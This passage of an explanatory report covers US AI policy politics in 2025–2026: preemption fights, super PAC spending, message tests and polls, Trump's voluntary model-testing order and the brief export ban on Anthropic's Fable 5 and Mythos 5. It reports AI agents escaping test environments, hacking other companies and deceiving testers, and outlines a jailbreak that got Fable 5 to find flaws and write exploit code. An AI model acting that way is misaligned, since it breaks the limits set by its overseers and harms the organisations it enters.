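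Exempting child safety laws could make such a bargain easier by dividing its opponents. Groups such as Common Sense Media have to fight a bill that overrides every state AI law in order to save rules on chatbots, and their lobbying also protects laws like SB 53. They would have less reason to get involved if the bill exempted child safety laws. At the 2025 hearing, Torney urged Congress to protect states' right to make their own AI policies. When Klobuchar asked whether it was a good idea to stop states from regulating AI, no witness said yes. These statements were about a general ban, so they do not show what the same people would say about one that exempted child safety laws.

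An exemption would also leave industry with part of the problem it wants Congress to solve. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA complained about conflicting state rules on online safety, such as laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data needed to make them. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, on the same panel, wanted states to keep control of children's online safety and Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A Republican can hold that view and support strong rules in both areas. The danger for frontier-safety advocates is that Congress might take over the regulation of catastrophic risk and then pass a weak standard, or none.

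No such trade had gone through by early December. The Senate had not accepted the House's version of KOSA, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stricter frontier laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

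## Campaigns aimed at Republican voters and tests of their messages, 2025 to 2026

Any federal law on AI would need Republican votes, and from late 2025 some safety advocates spent heavily to influence which Republicans were elected. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its purpose was to back candidates who wanted to regulate AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Other groups publicly brought together famous people from the left and right, or tested which arguments appealed to both conservatives and liberals.

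### Two party committees with the same donors

Public First has a separate super PAC for each party. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates. Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which works in Republican races, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which works in Democratic races. A Republican who received a leaflet from Defending Our Values would see a conservative-sounding name and a Republican in charge.

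The two committees draw on the same money. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that about 98 percent of the $8.4 million Stewart's committee had raised by the end of September came from other parts of the network. Their parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Transformer's *Public First* (2026) records that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a third committee in the network.

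After Anthropic's disputes with Sacks and the Pentagon, an opponent could tell Republican voters that a Republican committee was spending money from a company at odds with their president. Leading the Future, the rival network that wants lighter regulation, also has one arm for each party. Its largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The two party committees account for less than half of that. By 1 December, Stewart's had reported $7.9 million in independent spending on candidates and Carson's $18.5 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). The rest may include the nonprofit's own spending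 and transfers to other groups.

In practice the network spent much more on Democrats. It says it spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic primary in New York. That is almost twice what the Republican committee reported for all its races. Several of the Republicans the network supported also lost, while its Democrats did better, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying a TechCrunch report. One Republican it backed, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

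It is hard to tell from these results whether Republican voters wanted AI rules. Democrats did well across the country, and both networks spent mainly on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The ads also may not be about AI. Gold noted that Leading the Future's first ad for a Texas Republican called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly.

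### Bannon and Sanders on one stage

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom for the Pro-Human AI Assembly. In March the institute had published 33 principles for a movement it calls "pro-human", a name that leaves out the word "safety". The principles include that people must remain in charge of AI and that companies should be accountable for its effects.

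The speakers included Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser whose podcast Jim Banks had used a year earlier to promote his chip bill. Both attacked the power of technology executives but wanted very different policies, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI permanently. He hoped Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would agree on a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who said "We're not doomers," wanted to stop the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to expel Chinese nationals from American labs.

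Sanders wanted a treaty that would require cooperation with the government Bannon wanted to shut out. Lori Trahan, who also spoke, offered the more modest FRONTIER Act, which she said should "just be the start", Roll Call reported.

*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) described AI as "scrambling traditional political alliances". The summit shows that alarm about AI had spread to the populist right. But Bannon held no office and Sanders is an independent, so neither could commit a party to anything. Bannon gave his followers a conservative reason to distrust AI companies in the same week that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson were telling Republicans that Congress should not restrain those companies.

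### The Engagious focus groups

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a sponsor or give the number of participants or their scores. The firm wrote up the results as advice on winning support for safety rules, which suggests that its client favored such rules.

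Engagious recommends a script in this order:

1. Problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and the loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face break-in, as an example of a problem that is just emerging.
3. Future dangers, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or an AI system becomes a threat by itself.
4. Six specific measures that the government should take because companies are not taking safety seriously enough.

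Starting with familiar complaints was meant to earn a speaker enough trust to raise less familiar ones. The six measures were Energy Department testing, mandatory incident reports, a kill switch, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centers. The first four closely resembled bills Republicans had sponsored in Congress.

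In the first round, participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The part about catastrophe was less successful. It relied on warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. One reason may be that Vance and Sacks had both told Republicans to suspect the motives of companies that call for safety rules.

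For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked another company and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Engagious, which had not expected to need a real example, reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

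Besides introducing the new account, Engagious replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber, which had not persuaded people who use AI, with one that AI is dehumanizing. The firm also admitted in the new script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have helped. To isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story, the firm would have had to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in that story.

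Conservatives accepted regulation only "grudgingly" and preferred specific measures to the idea of more regulation, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. A few of the conservative men feared that rules would bind the United States but not China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which puts them closer to Sanders than to Bannon on that point.

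Focus groups like these can help show which arguments people understand and why they reject the others, but not how many Republicans would agree. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side, and participants doubted its claims about health, food and the economy. The firm lists no argument about losing to China in that script, so the script may have been weaker than the case Republican leaders make.

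### The AI Policy Institute's survey

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, giving advocates figures they could cite. The institute recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join and weighted the answers to match the electorate. It calls its work independent research, but it wrote the questions itself and gave the report a title that makes its preferred conclusion clear.

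In most of the main questions, people chose between two policies. The results below come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The party columns show the share of each party's respondents who chose the first option.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required government review of advanced models, or voluntary review | 65% to 22% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
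| Standards set by government, or by companies | 62% to 24% | 67% | 61% | 57% |
| Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% | 76% | 64% | 63% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% to 19% | 74% | 62% | 70% |
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Mandatory guardrails, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% | 64% | 69% | 66% |
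| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% | 56% | 60% |

A majority of Republicans preferred the more cautious option whenever the alternative was voluntary review, company standards or no regulation. Sixty-two percent of Republicans chose safety review even when the question contrasted safety with "AI opportunity", as Vance had in Paris.

The institute goes too far in calling the differences between the parties "negligible". It says the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans liked more, but its own figures show gaps of 12 points on two of the choices above and 17 points on the choice between a ban and no regulation. Democrats and Republicans were eight points apart on required review, but Harris and Trump voters were 12 points apart, 71 percent to 59 percent, according to the detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026). By a rough calculation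 from the survey's margin of error, a gap of less than about nine points between the parties could be due to chance.

Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which different people see different wordings. But the published tables show almost the whole sample answering these questions, so people seem to have seen the versions one after another. The versions also described different policies, with 59 percent supporting testing models for national security risks and 78 percent preferring mandatory guardrails to no regulation. The range therefore suggests that support did not depend on one phrase, but it does not measure the effect of changing the wording.

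Republican support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative offered. In a choice between the two, 56 percent of Republicans preferred the ban to no regulation, but 18 percent preferred it to guardrails. An advocate who reported only the first result could be truthful and still give a very misleading account of what Republicans wanted.

Some questions also made agreement easy. The institute says it mostly paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question on required review described two procedures and mentioned no drawback to either. Eighty-four percent of voters agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. That statement combined a factual claim with a demand and offered no opposing view. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys. In 2023, the institute had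 checked its panel by having the polling firm YouGov ask some of the same questions, and the results were similar. But YouGov used identical wording, so the check could not reveal a problem with the questions.

When a question described government experts already working with companies to test for cyberattacks and weapons, 65 percent of Republicans were favorable, compared with 56 percent of Democrats. This is consistent with the argument for presenting AI safety as a national security issue, but a simpler explanation is also possible: Republicans trusted a Republican administration to do the testing.

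Other polls found the same general support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, an academic institute, reported that majorities in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Carson's advocacy group, ARI (2026), reported a May 2026 poll of 750 Republican voters. In it, 71 percent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, and 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by the companies. The poll also found that 82 percent agreed that "Big Tech companies" should not be allowed to police themselves. Many Republicans already dislike the term "Big Tech", so the answer partly measures their opinion of the companies.

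### Support before a party leader objects

Eight days before the June survey began, Trump signed an order asking AI developers for voluntary cooperation, as Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* noted. The survey question did not mention the order, so Republicans could choose required review without knowingly disagreeing with him. Some of them might have answered differently if the question had mentioned it. Similarly, Republicans answered ARI's poll before Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police".

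*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, reports earlier research finding that people are more likely to follow cues from political leaders when an issue is complex or they are not much involved in it. Testing frontier models is a complex issue, and most voters are not much involved in it. A voter can sincerely support testing and then oppose it a few months later, after a leader he trusts has said it helps China.

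Pollsters could measure this by asking one random group of Republicans about required review in neutral terms and telling a second group that Trump opposes it before asking the same question. If 62 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second supported review, the cue would have lowered support by 22 points. Pollsters could also tell a third group that Hawley supports it, to test whether a Republican sponsor restores some of that support. No independent experiment testing party cues on AI safety policy in this way appears to have been published by December 2026.

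One advocacy poll did attach a party label. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, told 747 Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress. Seventy-one percent wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. Many would probably have opposed it anyway, so the figure alone does not show how much naming Trump affected their answers.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had voters read briefings and arguments for and against AI proposals, which experts on each side had reviewed, according to The Fulcrum. This method tests whether support survives a good counterargument better than a one-sentence poll question does. It doesn't test whether voters would follow a leader who opposed the proposals, which they may do even if the arguments against them had not changed their minds.

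*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) offers a partial comparison. In March 2024, 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans rated how important four features were when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Americans gave accuracy an average of 6.0, preventing dangerous or illegal content 5.7, reducing bias 5.5 and promoting positive social values 4.6. Ratings fell as the purpose became more contested, though the difference between preventing dangerous or illegal content and reducing bias was small.

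Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected Republicans to accept safety more readily than fairness as a reason for controlling what AI produces. Supporters of the Democrats and of Germany's Greens gave all four purposes, including safety, more importance than other people did. The researchers think cues from party leaders help explain this. But they did not assign cues to respondents, so people who already held these opinions may have been more likely to support those parties. "Safety" in the survey also meant keeping harmful content out of a chatbot's answers, and an American who wants that may have no opinion on whether the government should test frontier models.

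## The White House returns to model testing, January to August 2026

Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. The model that had most alarmed officials was Claude Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, which Trump had denounced in February.

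### The fight over military use

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of American citizens and for autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). RTÉ reported that the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, replied that it obeyed the law and that suppliers could not set terms for the use of their products.

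On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. In a post quoted in Rediff's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic AI* (2026), he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and complained about the "left-wing nut jobs" there. Hegseth said he was having the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*.

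Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" and said that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses. It also said Hegseth had claimed more power than the law gave him. By Anthropic's reading, a company that made aircraft parts for the military would have to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on Pentagon contracts but could still use it for everything else. The Pentagon's formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter's wording was equally narrow and that the company would go to court. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition in early June and that the litigation was still unresolved on 11 June.

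The dispute was about what the military could do with a working model, not whether the government should test models for catastrophic risk. Trump presented it as a question of who commands the armed forces. His post also linked Anthropic to the left, and it was the strongest party cue yet about an AI company known for its interest in safety. Sacks and Krishnan had made the same link about Anthropic and its allies in 2025, but mostly to an audience that followed technology policy.

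### Mythos and the postponed signing

In April Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Mythos Preview model and announced that the model had found thousands of software flaws that hackers could use to break into computers. NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026) put the number of organizations at about 200, including the U.S. government. A hospital can repair a flaw if it learns of it before a criminal uses it to shut down the hospital's systems, so the government had reasons both to keep such a model from attackers and to get it to defenders quickly.

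Trump's order did not name Mythos or Anthropic and said only that advanced AI created "new national security considerations". Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reported that concern over Mythos had triggered the order. The timing supports that account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, said the company had spent the previous ten weeks working with officials who were developing the approach in the order. The work therefore began in late April, soon after the release of Mythos Preview and less than two months after Trump had said the government would not do business with Anthropic again. It involved the Treasury, the Commerce Department, White House offices and national security agencies.

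The administration was divided. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs before companies can sell them. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. Reuters reported in *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to weaken the American position against China.

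Lennett attributes the delay to an overnight pressure campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had already left his White House post. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". According to Geo News, his call to Trump surprised White House staff, who had thought he supported the order.

The order changed little in the twelve days before Trump signed it. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, companies had pushed for 14, and Trump settled on 30. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the only other notable change required the agencies in charge to consult the commerce secretary. The May draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing, so its critics must have been worried about something else, perhaps the delay or that voluntary testing would become hard to refuse. In 2024,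 Republicans had raised a similar worry about Biden's reporting requirement.

### Who tests, for what and when

The order appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the system. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gave the deadline as 1 August. It was to work like this:

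1. The agencies write a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on has reached that level. The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners".
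4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may happen much earlier than its public release. Several news reports instead described them as coming before the public release. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview in April, and the public got a related model only in June. If the system had existed then, the government could have started testing Mythos Preview in March.

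The order attaches no penalty to a bad result. If the NSA found that a model could break into a bank's network, the developer could still release it. Developers could also refuse to take part in the testing. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorized a compulsory license or approval process for new models. The main practical effect of a bad result is that selected defenders may get the model early.

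The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could still test whether models can help with biological weapons under its own voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted models to CAISI for years, Reuters noted. In May the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also submit models, though the details later disappeared from its website.

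CAISI was already testing frontier models before release, so Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) goes too far in calling the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The order did give the work a higher rank, since an intelligence agency would now use secret tests to decide which models mattered, on the president's instructions. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, reasonably call this a notable shift for an administration that had favored a nearly hands-off approach.

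The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). The executive order does not contain the word "safety." The House Republican Policy Committee gave House Republicans a similar account in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a one-page summary about cybersecurity standards, stronger defenses and innovation.

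### Biden's requirement and Trump's invitation

Both presidents wanted the government to learn what frontier models could do, and neither gave it the power to stop a release.

| | Biden's reporting requirement, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority; no specific statute |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Models covered | Initially, those above a threshold of computing power | Those the NSA finds to have advanced cyber abilities |
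| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Agency in charge | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA decides which models qualify |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and the company's own tests | Access to the model |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's version goes further in one respect, because officials with access to a model can run new tests instead of relying on a company's report of the tests it chose to run. Measuring ability directly also avoids a weakness of Biden's threshold, which would miss a small model that was very good at hacking.

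But Trump's version covers far fewer dangers. Suppose a developer trained a very large model that could guide an amateur through making a virus but was mediocre at finding flaws in software. Biden's order would have required the developer to report the biological results. Under Trump's system the model would not qualify, and the government would learn about the danger only if CAISI tested it or the company volunteered the information. The order also includes nothing on loss of control, so the same is true of a model that deceives the people supervising it.

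The two presidents' justifications differ more than their cyber provisions do. Biden treated models' dangerous abilities as one of several risks to the public, alongside discrimination and lost jobs. Trump left out the civil rights and labor provisions that Republicans had disliked, and he described powerful models mainly as tools for defending American computers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry". The contrast is fair on whether companies had to take part but exaggerates how much Biden demanded of them.

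Trump also avoided the main legal objection of 2024, because a president doesn't need the Defense Production Act to make an offer that companies can decline. Like Biden, he still acted without Congress.

Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but told Geo News that the government needed the power to block dangerous systems. Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer, who had criticized Biden's order for bypassing Congress, attacked Trump's too, calling it a win for the military-industrial complex and its "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". He thought such an open-ended order could lead to government control over what AI systems produce. His criticism of both orders suggests that at least some opposition to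 Biden's was about executive power rather than the president's party.

### The government's part in taking Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work.

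Three days later the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either version. Kahn (2026) reported that the department used export controls. These can treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. The company said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the government had not ordered a complete shutdown.

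According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had disclaimed any plan for compulsory licensing. Bloomberg pointed out the contradiction in a report carried by Investor.bg as *Anthropic спря достъпа до водещи АІ модели заради забрана за чуждестранна употреба* ("Anthropic stopped access to leading AI models because of a ban on foreign use"). When the department lifted the controls, it wrote that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The two positions were legally compatible because Trump's disclaimer applied only to one section of his order, and another section preserved powers that departments already had.

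The ban was a response to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic later said its tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

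If those results are right, the jailbreak itself gave attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials had a reason to treat Fable differently from GPT-5.5, because Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. A small gap in the safeguards might have led someone to a larger one. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected someone eventually would.

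Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the U.S. government and others to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. This testing had not protected the company from a sudden ban. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

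The department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had been making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is not how AI researchers use the word.

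Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advanced abilities relevant to national security, tell them about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had promised Biden safety testing in 2023, but at that time its best models faced no ban. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to its security commitments. Some of this continued earlier work with the government, but the circumstances make it hard to call the new promises entirely voluntary.

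### Cato's charge of arbitrary power

After the midterm elections, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the White House's use of its evaluation framework had shown that officials with too much discretion will probably use it "arbitrarily and unfairly", citing the administration's treatment of Anthropic. The administration defended its actions on national security grounds. In the June fact sheet, it had also said it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and wanted the "best and safest tech" to reach users quickly.

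The White House issued that fact sheet before the ban, so it can't be used to rebut a complaint about the ban. The best evidence for Cato's view is that the department restricted Fable over results that Anthropic said other companies' models could match. Trump's attack on the company in February is also a reason to doubt that officials treated it neutrally in June. Bove reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

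Yet Amazon's researchers, not Trump's allies, raised the security concern, and the department lifted the ban within three weeks. An administration mainly interested in punishing Anthropic could have kept it longer. Cato's description of the framework is also imprecise, because the Commerce Department imposed the ban under export law while the agencies still had seven weeks to design the voluntary system. The episode is better evidence about the powers the government already had than about the June order.

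Cato proposed requiring the government to persuade a judge before shutting down any model, under a clear definition of catastrophic risk and with a faster procedure for emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary act first, with any court challenge coming afterward. Cato acknowledged that protecting speech could slow the response to a safety incident, but it feared that any president with unchecked discretion could silence companies whose models produced content he disliked. Republican attorneys general had made much the same argument against Biden in 2024.

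## Industry warnings, Trump's "hoax" charge and the midterms, September to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI systems from three American companies got into computers they had no permission to use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and reached four other services, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations, and a Meta model hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Each incident began in a test that should have contained the model.

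On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", as quoted in the Associated Press article *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The news agency ANI summarized his proposals as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

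Sam Altman agreed that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", though he mainly asked the government for help with international coordination. Elon Musk also endorsed a slowdown, although in May he had reportedly pressed Trump to delay the order on voluntary testing. Their statements made it harder to present the call for caution as one company's campaign.

### Trump calls the danger a hoax

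On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen", Basu reported. The next day he posted repeatedly about AI on social media. He dismissed as a hoax the idea of AI taking over the world, destroying humanity, "and all other things bad", comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he said the people warning about AI and data centers were "the same people" who had warned about climate change.

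Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post, quoted most fully in the Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China and told "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

Earlier party cues had mostly linked safety advocates and Anthropic to the left. In September Trump told supporters that the danger itself was invented, and he grouped it with older disputes, including his impeachments. Republicans with no opinion about AI agents probably had one about the impeachments, and most of his supporters had taken his side in these disputes years before.

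Trump and his allies opposed regulation for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks and other investors close to Trump thought the leading labs wanted regulation because it would protect them from competitors. A Republican could accept either account of the labs' motives and oppose the rules.

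Trump did treat some AI risks as real. In the same posts he took credit for stopping Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and said his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The administration had used such power against Anthropic's newest models in June. He seems to have objected mostly to anyone but the president deciding how to control AI.

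### Johnson's case for self-policing

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on NBC on 13 September that he would recall the House for a vote on AI "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major labs to meet first. Two days later he told reporters that companies wanting to slow down should do so without waiting for the government. He rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported.

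Sacks had also told the labs to slow themselves down. But a lab that slows down alone bears all the losses and removes only part of the danger. If Anthropic held back a model for six months of extra testing and xAI did not, Anthropic would probably lose customers, and the public would be no safer from xAI's model. A federal law could make both companies wait, but not a Chinese lab, so Johnson's point about China is harder to answer. Both Amodei and Altman had asked for international cooperation.

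Johnson also offered a milder reading of Trump's posts, saying the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. That reading does not fit the words "all other things bad", but it let Republicans agree with Trump and still worry about hacking.

In the Senate, John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Republican whip, did not expect a vote on any AI bill soon. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying. Negotiators were considering much more than self-policing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that their draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government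 block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### Democrats without an agreed plan

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called a caucus meeting for 15 September to discuss how to respond to the warnings. Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Basu concluded that congressional Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but had no doctrine comparable to Trump's and disagreed over whether to halt AI development altogether.

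Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI allow federal safety reviews of its models. Jeffries pointed to Lori Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act, which some Democrats disliked because it would override state laws. Representative Ro Khanna of California called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

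These proposals would do very different things. A select committee, for example, could question Altman under oath but could not stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Some Democrats also had the next presidential election in mind. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, published a plan to regulate AI on 22 September, one of several such plans from possible 2028 candidates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

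### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the strictest limits. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a theoretical AI that would far surpass human abilities, but a criminal law needs a more exact definition.

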